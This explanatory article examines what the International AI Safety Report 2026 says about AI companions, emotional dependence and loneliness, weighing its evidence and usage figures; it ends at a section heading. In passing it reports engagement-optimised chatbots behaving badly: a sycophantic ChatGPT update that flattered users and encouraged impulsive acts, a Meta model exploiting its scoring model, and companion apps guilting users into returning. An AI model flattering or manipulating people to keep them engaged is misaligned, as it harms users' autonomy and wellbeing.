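# AI companions and emotional dependence in the International AI Safety Report 2026

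## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is an AI companion?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The second edition, published in February 2026, covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses, among many other topics. It also briefly discusses AI companions and the users who become emotionally dependent on them. AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or some other intimate role.

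### Where the report comes from

The UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, the countries present agreed to support an international report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems of the time. The summit chair's statement, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023), sets out the terms. The UK had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, to lead the report, and a panel of government representatives would advise him. The report would summarise existing research rather than produce new research, and would not recommend policies. Every claim in it about companions therefore rests on an existing study that readers can check.

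An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, with the UK's AI Safety Institute as its secretariat, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. The first full edition followed in January 2025. It was the work of 100 AI experts, according to the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio's team released the second edition on 3 February 2026, according to the PR Newswire press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A summit in India was due later that month.

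A team of over 30 people, led by Bengio, wrote the second edition of the report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate and made the final decisions on content.

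The panel gave only technical feedback, so nominating a member did not mean that a government endorsed the findings. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists one representative nominated by each of 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The United States attended the Bletchley summit but is not on the panel's list. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but no company known chiefly for a companion app.

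The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses evidence published before December 2025. Research on AI companions has moved quickly since then, and much of the research now available appeared too late to be included.

### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

Bengio and colleagues define AI companions as chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users", often by taking on intimate social roles. Replika, on the market since 2017, is the standard example. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are built for many tasks. Developers of companion apps openly advertise the intimate roles. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examine five of the most popular companion apps as of November 2025 and quote an app-store description that offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend".

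Systems built for different purposes reply differently to a user in distress. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares how GPT-4.1, Replika and Character.AI respond when a user discloses distress. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, and Character.AI is a platform where users create and share characters. The estimated probability of an answer with practical help was 0.25 higher for GPT-4.1 than for Character.AI, and 0.30 higher than for Replika. Replika mostly asked a follow-up question, which keeps the person talking about the feeling.

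AI companions and assistants are much more alike than their marketing suggests. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that they increasingly run on the same software, and that companions differ in their "relational purpose" and the settings that serve it. People also use assistants as companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 18% of the conversations there concerned ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design as a companion. Bengio and colleagues cite research on users who formed a relationship with a chatbot by accident while getting work done. Any count of "companion users" therefore depends on whether it is based on the product or on how people use it.

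### From language model to companion

An AI companion starts as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers so that it holds a conversation instead of continuing a document. At this stage it has no particular character. Four additions turn it into a companion, and none requires a new kind of AI.

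The first is a persona, which in most cases is just text. The app puts a description in front of the user's message before it reaches the model. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) reproduces one for a spoken companion. It begins "You are a warm, witty AI companion" and includes instructions to be honest about being an AI and to come across as a quick-witted friend. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's full method in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model receives general instructions, then the character's description, then the conversation so far, as one long text, and writes the next reply. Users often supply part of the description. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) lists background, persona, avatar and voice among the things people can choose. Some apps add other components, such as the scripted dialogue that Replika's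 makers combine with their own and other companies' language models.

A language model does not by itself remember earlier conversations, so a companion app has to store notes and feed the relevant ones back in. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three layers: a summary of each session, a set of remembered episodes, and a continually updated profile of the user. The system scored 11.4% higher for emotional intelligence than giving the model the entire past conversation. Another language model did the scoring, and the authors work for the company that makes the system, so the figure is weak evidence about what users would notice. The design is fairly typical. Replika also keeps layered memories, some of which the user can see and edit, and its makers advise users to upvote a correct recollection to reinforce it.

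Voice and appearance make the character seem more present. Replika offers voice calls, video and "proactive check-ins", which let the app start a conversation. Rauh and colleagues describe an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish, and a diary of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. The diary is also generated and records no real experiences, but it gives the impression that the character's life continues when the app is closed.

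The last addition is tuning on people's reactions, and here the commercial aim enters the model's behaviour directly. The clearest early account comes from the companion app Chai. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, took records of real conversations and labelled each of the chatbot's replies automatically. In the most successful version a reply counted as engaging if the user carried on talking and did not press the button that asks for a different answer. A second, smaller model learned to estimate the probability of that outcome:

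R(reply) = P(engaging | reply, conversation so far)

For each user message, the chatbot drafted several replies, four in the standard set-up, and the app showed only the one with the highest R. After thirty days, the share of new users who were still active was about 30% higher than in a group whose chatbot lacked the scoring model. When Irvine and colleagues scored replies only on whether the user continued the conversation, conversations grew even longer but retention rose by only 12%, so a company has to choose whether to aim for longer conversations or more returning users.

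Meta's method is less direct. Nie and colleagues started from the Llama 3.1 model and went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, with engagement as the stated goal. The main reward in training came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team found users' own signals too noisy for this, and instead used two of them (a thumbs-up, and whether the person continued within ten minutes) to help select training examples. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them once they had started. The exception was version 12, which Meta's scoring model rated far above its predecessor. Use per active user fell by 2.9% because the training had exploited quirks in the scoring model that did not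 match real people's preferences.

General-purpose chatbots go through similar training. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for a ChatGPT update, and the model became markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the change to those ratings, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

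It is hard to know how far other companion makers go in this direction. Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational AI largely opaque, and Chai and Meta are unusual in having published so much. A rise in engagement also does not show that anyone has become dependent, because people also come back to things they enjoy and benefit from.

### Why companions count as a risk to autonomy

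Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which arise when many people use a technology. They place companions in the last group, under "risks to human autonomy". A companion can leave a user less able to run their own life even when it works as its maker intended and nobody is using it maliciously.

The writers define autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. They divide it into authenticity, agency and competence. Authenticity means that one's values and motives are one's own, not the product of manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, and the other two depend on it.

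A man who sings in a choir on Thursdays might start talking to a companion app most evenings. One Thursday at six, the app sends a message saying that his companion misses him, and he stays at home. If he thought it over and would rather chat, his autonomy is intact. If he stayed because the message made him feel guilty, a company gave him that motive, and his authenticity has suffered. If he meant to chat for ten minutes and leave at seven but could not stop, his self-regulation failed, and so did his competence. If the choir gives his place away after a winter of absences, he has also lost some agency, because he can no longer go back even when he wants to. The message is realistic, since all five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined nudged users to return regularly, for example with notifications or with worry about their absence.

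The autonomy classification fits dependence better than loneliness, since a person can freely choose a solitary life. Bengio and colleagues connect loneliness to autonomy by arguing that mental health affects people's capacity to hold accurate beliefs and act on their values, though they call this link indirect. They also grant that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but leave open whether an AI companion can do the same. Autonomy is also hard to measure because researchers have no agreed definition of it for interactions between people and AI. The companion studies in the report measure loneliness, emotional dependence and social contact, so readers have to infer the effect on autonomy.

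### What different studies can show

Those studies come in three basic designs. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups should be alike at the start and a later difference is probably due to the conditions. Companies do this routinely. Nie and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned Meta's users to a new or an old model for a week. They measured engagement, but the same design could be used to measure loneliness. In a survey, researchers ask people questions at one point in time. The report's example, with 404 regular companion users, can show why people say they use companions. But if the heaviest users in a survey are also the loneliest, that association doesn't show whether use led to loneliness or the reverse. In the third design, researchers follow the same people over time, which helps establish the order of events. *Living with AI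 Companions* (2026) reports that, among 439 chatbot users who answered a second survey, those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more socially engaged with them later. Even then, something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could have caused both, and people who drop out between surveys may differ from those who stay. Bengio and colleagues found few studies of this kind on long-term chatbot use.

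## What does the report say about companions and dependence?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has very little text about AI companions. Bengio and colleagues give them one sentence in the executive summary, one key point in section 2.3.2 (on human autonomy), and the two-paragraph Box 2.6 in the same section. A short paragraph near the box covers emotional dependence on chatbots of all kinds. Section 2.1.2, on manipulation, also mentions companions a few times. The list of seven key developments since the previous edition does not mention companions.

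The claims vary in strength from one place to the next, and they concern different people.

| Place | Claim | People concerned | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | "A small share" show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement | Users of companion apps | None |
| Key points of 2.3.2 | "Some studies" report increased loneliness and less social interaction; the evidence is "early-stage and mixed" | Frequent users | None |
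| Box 2.6 | Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, dependence and less human contact; others find less loneliness, or no effect | Mainly heavy users of companions | Seven |
| Main text of 2.3.2 | A subset have developed, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence" | Users of chatbots in general | Three |
| Section 2.1.2 | Products optimised for engagement "can foster psychological dependence" | Users of such products, including some companions | Three |
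| Section 2.1.2 | Some users "have developed strong emotional dependence" | Users of companion apps | One |

The executive summary and the key points have no references on any subject, so the two blanks at the top of the table are normal. Readers checking those claims have to find the corresponding passage in the body of the report, which sometimes matches them poorly.

### Three versions of the loneliness finding

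Section 2.3.2 gives no figure for the proportion of companion users who became lonelier, so it has no measurement to support "a small share". The closest figures come from OpenAI and cover ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened attachment (0.15% in a given week) or of an acute mental health crisis. Neither figure measures loneliness or covers companion apps.

The key points are worded more carefully. They attribute the finding to "some studies" and limit it to frequent users, which also makes it a different claim. If the 200 heaviest users out of 1,000 score higher on a loneliness questionnaire than the rest, that is a finding about frequent users, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,000 became lonelier. It could be none, if lonely people simply use the app more. The word "increased" adds to the confusion because in a one-time survey it can only mean lonelier than other users, though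 most readers will take it to mean lonelier than before.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives its fullest and best account in Box 2.6. It states only that heavy use "is associated with" loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. It adds that other studies found a reduction in loneliness, or no measurable effect on dependence or social health, and that the outcome seems to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and the pattern of use. The executive summary includes none of this, so a minister who read only the summary would not learn that the findings are mixed.

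The report cites five works for the link between heavy use and these problems, but only three are research studies. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users. Laestadius and colleagues qualitatively analysed harms among people who had become dependent on Replika. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a randomised trial, but their participants used ChatGPT, not a companion app. The other two works are an editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, "Emotional risks of AI companions demand attention", and a feature by the journalist David Adam in *Nature*. Both are reasonable guides to the subject, but they discuss other people's research and add no new evidence.

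On the other side, the box cites De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* and Guingrich and Graziano's randomised trial of a companion chatbot, which is the source of the null result. It cites the Replika analysis by Laestadius and colleagues for both relief from loneliness and harm. "Mixed" is a fair description of this evidence.

### The dependence claim is mostly about ChatGPT

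In section 2.3.2, Bengio and colleagues write that some users "have developed or are at risk of developing pathological emotional dependence". Because of the "or", this would be true even if most of these users were only at risk. The executive summary's sentence on companions does not mention emotional dependence.

The paragraph cites three works. The first, OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, is the source of the 0.15% figure. OpenAI was looking for conversations with potentially heightened emotional attachment, and the report calls the problem "pathological". The second, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-Being on ChatGPT* (2025) by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, found that signs of dependence were associated with high usage. The report attributes this finding to "other studies" but cites only this one. The third, by Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues, supplies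 the definition of emotional dependence. It presents a psychological questionnaire and has no data on how common dependence on chatbots is.

Both sources of data concern ChatGPT, and OpenAI employees worked on both. The report puts an asterisk on any reference that an AI company published or that has more than half of its authors at one. OpenAI's own account has an asterisk, but the Phang paper doesn't because most of its authors were at MIT. The rule is sensible enough, but a reader who relied on the asterisks would think the Phang paper was independent of OpenAI, whose product it examines.

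According to the paragraph's heading, "some user groups" are at risk, but the paragraph does not identify any by age, health or circumstances. The only pattern it mentions is that dependence is more common among heavy users, which the word "dependence" already nearly implies.

Section 2.3.2 uses weaker wording for companion apps. Box 2.6 mentions a "concern" that they may encourage addictive behaviour or create emotional dependence, and lists dependence among the things associated with heavy use. The report's firmest statement about dependence is therefore about a product that its maker did not design as a companion. The likely reason is a lack of data. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have limited access to records of real conversations, including those from companion apps, and that this holds back independent evaluation. They cite a figure published by OpenAI but no equivalent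 from Replika or Character.AI, so readers can't tell from the report whether dependence is rarer or more common on those apps.

### Stronger wording in the section on manipulation

Section 2.1.2 discusses companions in the part of the report on malicious use, although the report acknowledges that dependence on AI usually comes about unintentionally. It includes dependence there partly because attachment could make manipulation easier. The report cites recent research suggesting that people who interact with an AI system for longer, and in more personal ways, are more likely to find its output persuasive. It adds that these systems could become more influential if users grow more attached to them and ask them for more advice. This last claim is a forecast, drawn from an article by Kirk and colleagues arguing that designers should take human–AI relationships into account.

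This section also has the boldest claim about companions in the parts of the report that deal with them. According to the writers, "multiple studies have found" that products optimised for engagement, such as some companions, can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. They cite nine works, and these are a good deal weaker than the sentence:

- For dependence there are three. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali's *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* describes itself in its subtitle as a call to examine the question. The second is the ChatGPT paper by Phang and colleagues. The third, by De Freitas and colleagues, looks at how Replika users reacted when an update changed their companion.
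- For harmful beliefs there are four, among them a conceptual essay (Lehman's *Machine Love*) and a general survey of research on sycophancy.
- For dangerous actions there are two, an article on ethics and an article on law, both about Character.AI.

None of the three works on dependence compares a product optimised for engagement with a similar one that was not, so they can't show that the optimisation fosters dependence. Among the other six, Williams, Carroll and colleagues come closest to testing the mechanism. They trained language models on user feedback and looked for manipulation, but their users were simulated. "Multiple studies have found" is too strong for these sources, though the claim may well be true, and the engagement training at Chai and Meta makes it plausible.

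A few paragraphs later, the International AI Safety Report 2026 states that some users have developed strong emotional dependence or delusions, or have taken their own lives after long interactions with chatbots, and that investigations are continuing. The only source for the claim about dependence is again the study of the Replika update. Grief over a changed companion is good evidence of attachment, but the definition of dependence in section 2.3.2 requires more, including craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission and self-deception.

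### How the wording changed between editions

The text of the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was finished in late 2024, before most of the research on companions came out. Of the 13 works cited in Box 2.6 of the 2026 report, 11 are dated 2025, and one of the other two is a philosophical essay on autonomy from 2000.

In October 2025 the UK government published a short update from Bengio's team, with the same two lead writers as the 2026 edition. The update has a two-paragraph section on companions, alongside sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and jobs, but the list of highlights at the front does not mention companions. It describes the risks of companions as "underexplored" and likely to vary with the user, the use and the software. It does not connect these risks to autonomy.

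The October update called dependence and harmful beliefs "suggested risks" and referred to "reported cases" of self-harm. In February, section 2.1.2 of the report stated that multiple studies had found these effects. The October update had already cited all nine works that the section used for dependence, harmful beliefs and dangerous actions.

The treatment of loneliness changed even more. The October update mentioned loneliness, along with depression, only as a problem that companions might relieve. In the February edition's executive summary, increased loneliness was the main finding about companions. The October update had already cited the randomised trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues and David Adam's feature. For the link to loneliness, the February edition added the survey of 404 users, the Replika analysis and the editorial. The survey and the Replika analysis had been available since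 2024, so the change came more from wider reading than from new discoveries.

In one respect, the writers were more cautious in February than in October. The October section ended by stating that overreliance on AI and inappropriate relationships with it were "already causing documented harms in current deployments", citing a Google DeepMind report on the ethics of AI assistants. The February edition has no such sentence in its passages on companions, and section 2.3.2 states that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

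A second update, which the UK government published in November 2025, dealt with risk management, including technical safeguards.

### What the companion passages leave out

The two paragraphs on mitigations in Section 2.3.2 offer nothing specific to companions. They cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough checking, and AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools well. The proposals include making people more accountable for their decisions and running "reliance drills", which test whether an organisation's staff depend too much on an AI system. These might help a radiologist who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, but it is hard to see how they would help someone who cannot stop talking to an AI companion.

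The most relevant idea, in section 2.1.2, is that developers could train models to promote users' wellbeing or autonomy. This would require balancing what people want in the moment, such as more conversation, against what they would want on reflection. Bengio and colleagues present this as difficult, and warn that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful emotional applications. Neither section discusses age checks, limits on notifications or breaks in long sessions. Bengio and colleagues write in the box that chatbot design affects the outcome, but they don't name any design features that make it better or worse, which a regulator would need to know.

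Children are also nearly absent. Section 2.3.2 mentions them in a sentence about education, where early use of AI may influence their skills and habits. Yet several of the works it cites are about young people. The study cited for the claim that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier AI use looked at adolescents. The trial cited for improvements in depression tested a chatbot with young people in Jordan. One of the newspaper articles on suicide is about a teenager who confided in ChatGPT. The section gives no ages for any of these, so a reader would assume that the findings were about users in general.

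The report's scope partly explains this. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects such as privacy and bias that the 2025 edition had covered. Companions fit this focus poorly because a companion app does not need the most capable models. The writers wanted to leave broader social questions to other bodies, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

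That panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report's findings cover seven areas, one of which combines autonomy with child safety and with "cultural and individual flourishing". Bengio's report does not give child safety a place in its section on autonomy. The panel also describes a version of the evidence dilemma, warning that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. In the statement Xinhua quotes, Bengio discusses deceptive AI and catastrophic harm but not companions.

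### How a newspaper turned an association into a cause

The Irish Examiner's *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* overstates the report's finding on loneliness. The headline suggests that people in general have become lonelier, which the report does not claim. The opening sentence is narrower, but it states that using AI as a companion "is making some more lonely" and reducing their social contact. That wording presents an association as a cause and leaves out the studies that found less loneliness.

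The newspaper is only partly to blame, because its sentence is close to the one in the executive summary. A journalist who read that companion users "show patterns of increased loneliness" could easily conclude that the companions caused it. The caption under the article's photograph is more faithful to the report. It repeats, almost word for word, the sentence from section 2.1.2 on dependence, delusions and suicide, including the caveat that investigations are continuing.

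The Irish Examiner also describes the report as "backed by" the EU, the UK and China. They nominated members of its advisory panel, but that did not commit them to the findings. The newspaper could have opened more accurately by saying that some studies find heavy users of companions to be lonelier, while others find that companions relieve loneliness or make no difference.

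## How many people use AI companions, and why?

Nobody has a reliable count of AI companion users. Bengio and colleagues write in the key points of section 2.3.2 that some apps have reached "tens of millions of users", and in Box 2.6 that some have tens of millions of *active* users. The first claim is true of both Replika and Character.AI. The second was true of Character.AI in 2024 but is probably false for Replika.

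### Where "tens of millions" comes from

Box 2.6 cites three papers for the figure, and two of them only repeat numbers from other sources. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 people, but took its count of over 30 million registered Replika users from an interview with Replika's chief executive and its count of over 20 million Character.AI users from a statistics website. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) studied the characters that Character.AI users create, and took its figure of over 20 million monthly active users from an October 2024 *New York Times* article.

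The third paper, *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to an independent count. It covers 110 platforms, using data for January to March 2025 from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic. Romantic and sexual companion sites had about 29 million unique visitors a month. "Mixed-use" products, which combine roles such as friend, coach and partner, had about 13 million. Yet Character.AI, which is in the mixed-use group, supposedly had 20 million users by itself. The gap is probably due to Qian and colleagues using a free trial account with little data on mobile apps.

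In the update to the report that the UK government published in October 2025, some services "report having" tens of millions of active users. The February 2026 version omits the word "report" and so presents a company's claim as fact.

### Registered, monthly and weekly users

A registered user is anyone who has created an account, including someone who tried the app once years ago and never came back. A monthly active user has opened it at least once in the past month, and a weekly active user at least once in the past week. Someone who opens the app once a month appears in every monthly count but only about one weekly count in four.

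| App | Number | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 2 million | Active users, period not stated | July 2023 |
| Replika | Over 30 million | Registered users | August 2024 |
| Character.AI | Over 20 million | Monthly active users | October 2024 |
| Character.AI | Over 21.6 million | Accounts created in the US | March 2025 |
| Character.AI | About 139,000 | Paying subscribers | October 2026 |

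Replika had 30 million registered users in 2024, about fifteen times the roughly 2 million active users the company reported a year earlier. The lower figure appears in Kahn (2023), *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, along with 500,000 paying subscribers. Even with a year between the two counts, Replika would have had to grow at an extraordinary rate for most of its registered users to be active. A more recent interview, MindSite News' *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, gives the company's figure as over 30 million "users" without specifying which kind. These are probably registered users too, since the figure matches the 2024 total.

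Character.AI's monthly figure is much larger but may be out of date. In October 2026 a group of US state attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that the platform had more than 20 million monthly active users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The figure was the same two years earlier, before the company stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters and then ran out of money, so the current number could be well below 20 million. The company's notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), explained that the platform was still running but would close if no buyer would keep it going. Less than 0.7% of monthly users are subscribers, according to 杨 (2026) in *Character.AI破产启示录*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews.

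News coverage of Character.AI's bankruptcy has confused accounts with people. California's attorney general referred to more than 21 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), but the headline of Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026) gives the figure as 21 million users. One person can open several accounts, and many accounts are unused.

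Adding up the apps' user counts would not give a total either, because some people use more than one app. A bigger problem is deciding which products to include. Qian and colleagues count Snapchat's built-in chatbot, My AI, as a companion, and cite an estimate that about 150 million people use it. That is several times the number of active users of Replika and Character.AI combined, but many of those people may use My AI only for practical tasks, such as finding a recipe.

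Estimates of the time people spend differ just as much. Character.AI's chief executive put average use at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Qian and colleagues found that visitors to mixed-use sites came about 16 times a month and stayed six minutes each time, or roughly an hour and a half a month in total. The heaviest users may prefer the mobile app, which web data misses, and the company may have averaged only over people who opened the app that day.

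### How much ordinary chatbot use is emotional?

General-purpose chatbots have far more users than any companion app. ChatGPT reached one billion monthly app users by June 2026, according to an estimate from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*. If 2% of those people used it as a companion, they would equal Character.AI's claimed monthly audience.

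Surveys suggest that emotional use of AI is very common. *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’* (Pillay, 2026), a TIME article, reports that two-thirds of regular AI users turned to it at least once a month for emotional support and advice on sensitive personal issues. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gathered the data from 70 countries.

Records of conversations with Claude and ChatGPT suggest that people rarely use these chatbots for companionship. According to Qian and colleagues, Anthropic analysed nearly 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025 and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning emotional or personal. Companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5% of conversations. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment, a narrower category, in 0.03% of ChatGPT messages.

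Most of the gap arises because survey figures are shares of people, while log figures are shares of messages or conversations. If 100 people each send 100 messages a month, and 66 of them each use three of those messages to discuss a personal worry, then 66% of the people have sought support but only about 2% of the messages concern it. OpenAI's measurement shows a smaller gap of the same kind. The 0.03% of messages came from 0.15% of weekly users, a share five times as large.

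Some of the remaining difference between the survey and log estimates comes from definitions. The survey's category would include a woman who asks ChatGPT once how to tell her sister about a divorce, which few people would call companionship. Logs can undercount, because a classifier may label the conversation as writing if she asks for help wording the message. The survey also covered only regular AI users, so its two-thirds figure doesn't apply to the whole population.

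Qian and colleagues used the log data and a trial to estimate that between 3.4% and 39.8% of general-purpose chatbot use is companion-like. Neither end of that range is reliable. The lower figure is the sum of Anthropic's two percentages, which probably counts some conversations twice. The upper figure comes from 327 trial participants whom researchers asked to use ChatGPT, some of them by voice, for at least five minutes a day for a month. The paper's appendix gives 39.8% both as the share for casual conversation alone and as the total for casual conversation, emotional support and role-play, although the three shares it lists add up to about 64%.

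The paper's figure of 1.1 to 2.2 billion monthly visits to AI companions worldwide consists mostly of estimated companion-like visits to ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Without those visits, the figure is roughly 300 million a month.

For policy, the survey figure is the better guide to how many people ever bring personal troubles to a chatbot, and the logs are the better guide to what share of chatbot use this makes up. Neither measures how many people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner.

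### Why people use companions

The International AI Safety Report's main evidence on motives is the survey by Liu and colleagues, who recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, an online service that supplies people for studies. Participants were at least 18, fluent in English, and had used a companion chatbot weekly for at least a month. The researchers aimed for 385 people, enough for a 5% margin of error, but that margin applies only to random samples, and these were volunteers from one website. About 94% lived in the United States and 60% were men. Most were in their early thirties, whereas more than half of Character.AI's users are 24 or younger, according to the SimilarWeb data that Lee and Joseph cite.

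Snapchat's My AI was the most common product (32%), ahead of Character.AI (30%) and Replika (23%). Nearly four in five participants usually chatted for half an hour or less at a time. Only 1.3%, about five people, had sessions of more than four hours, so the survey provides little evidence about extreme use.

Curiosity about the technology was the most common reason for starting to use AI companions, with 31% of answers, followed by entertainment with 26%. The most common reasons for continuing were entertainment (24%) and curiosity (21%). Companionship made up 12% of the reasons for starting and 10% of those for continuing. Liu and colleagues describe the 12% as a share of participants, but their chart shows shares of all answers, and people could choose several. The share of people who chose companionship is therefore higher than these percentages, though the ranking is the same. If people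 chose two reasons on average, 12% of answers would mean that about a quarter of them gave companionship as a reason for starting.

The characters people create on Character.AI also suggest that entertainment is a reason for using it. Lee and Joseph examined the opening messages of 2.1 million characters and linked about one in four to a particular fandom, such as a game or an anime series. Their method was cautious, so the true share is probably higher. Many other characters set up a story, for example an arranged marriage or a toxic relationship. A user may spend hours in such a story without seeing the character as a friend.

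People who use AI companions for fun may still talk to them about their problems. In the survey, mental health made up 14% of the answers about conversation topics, and relationships with other people made up 11%. The most common answer was casual conversation, at 26%.

### Seven kinds of user

Liu and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort the participants into seven groups with similar personalities, social lives and habits of use.

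| Type | Share | Loneliness | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Low | Outgoing, with strong social networks |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | Below average | Long sessions and strong emotional engagement |
| Lonely light | 15% | High | Anxious, with low self-esteem |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | High | Little social life, positive about chatbots |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Low | Sceptical of AI, practical purposes |
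| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | High | Little trust in other people |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Average | Short, casual chats |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users both scored high on "problematic use", which covers things like losing control over one's use and feeling low when the chatbot is unavailable, but only the second group was lonely. A rule that treated every heavy user as a lonely person in trouble would therefore be wrong about many of them.

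The groups are not clearly separated, however. A standard measure of how well people fit their assigned group runs from −1 to 1, and here it averaged −0.04, which means the typical participant fitted a neighbouring group about as well as their own. Some of the group names are also misleading. The "lonely light" users, for example, had average usage. The table usefully describes the variety among users, but a clinician could not use it to sort patients.

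### How use related to loneliness

People with longer chatbot sessions were slightly lonelier. The correlation was 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and was barely statistically significant. How often people used a chatbot was not significantly related to loneliness.

The link between session length and loneliness also weakened when Liu and colleagues accounted for other differences between people. Their model predicted each person's loneliness from several characteristics at once and explained about half of the variation. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, had a coefficient of 0.36, and social network size had one of −0.32. The coefficient for session length was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. How anxious people were and how many friends they had therefore predicted their loneliness far better than how long they chatted.

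Problematic use was still associated with loneliness (coefficient 0.17). Liu and colleagues suggest that longer sessions create more opportunity for problematic habits, which then make loneliness worse. Their data fit the reverse just as well, because a lonely person may find it harder to stop. The survey is weak support for the link in Box 2.6 between heavy use and loneliness, and the randomised trials are a better test of whether there is an effect.

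### Children and adolescents

Liu and colleagues excluded minors from their survey, but Character.AI's records give a partial picture of minors' use. Of the 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, more than 2.1 million, or about one in ten, had a declared age under 18, according to the attorneys general's notice that Bot Mutiny describes.

The true share of children is probably higher. The attorneys general argue that the platform lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and so recorded many children as adults. Qian and colleagues cite research by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which found that a third of children give a false age of 18 or over on social media. In their own traffic data, 18-to-24-year-olds make up nearly 39% of users of mixed-use and romantic products, and they suspect that many of these users are younger.

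These are counts of accounts and visits, so they are a poor measure of how many children talk to companions today. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) refers to the chats of 2.1 million minors, but the number of children could be lower if some had several accounts, or higher if many lied about their age. The accounts also date from before Character.AI restricted under-18s in late 2025. They cover only one companion platform, so they don't measure the share of all children who have an AI companion, and they can't be added to figures for teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework.

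## How does a person become attached to a chatbot?

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the most common reasons for starting to use a chatbot were curiosity and entertainment. Attachment, meaning that people miss the chatbot, rely on it and feel understood by it, tends to come later. The usual explanations are that a chatbot is always available, remembers what people tell it, seems human and agrees with them, and that its maker may have trained it to keep them talking. Experiments support some of these explanations much better than others.

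### Relationships that started as something else

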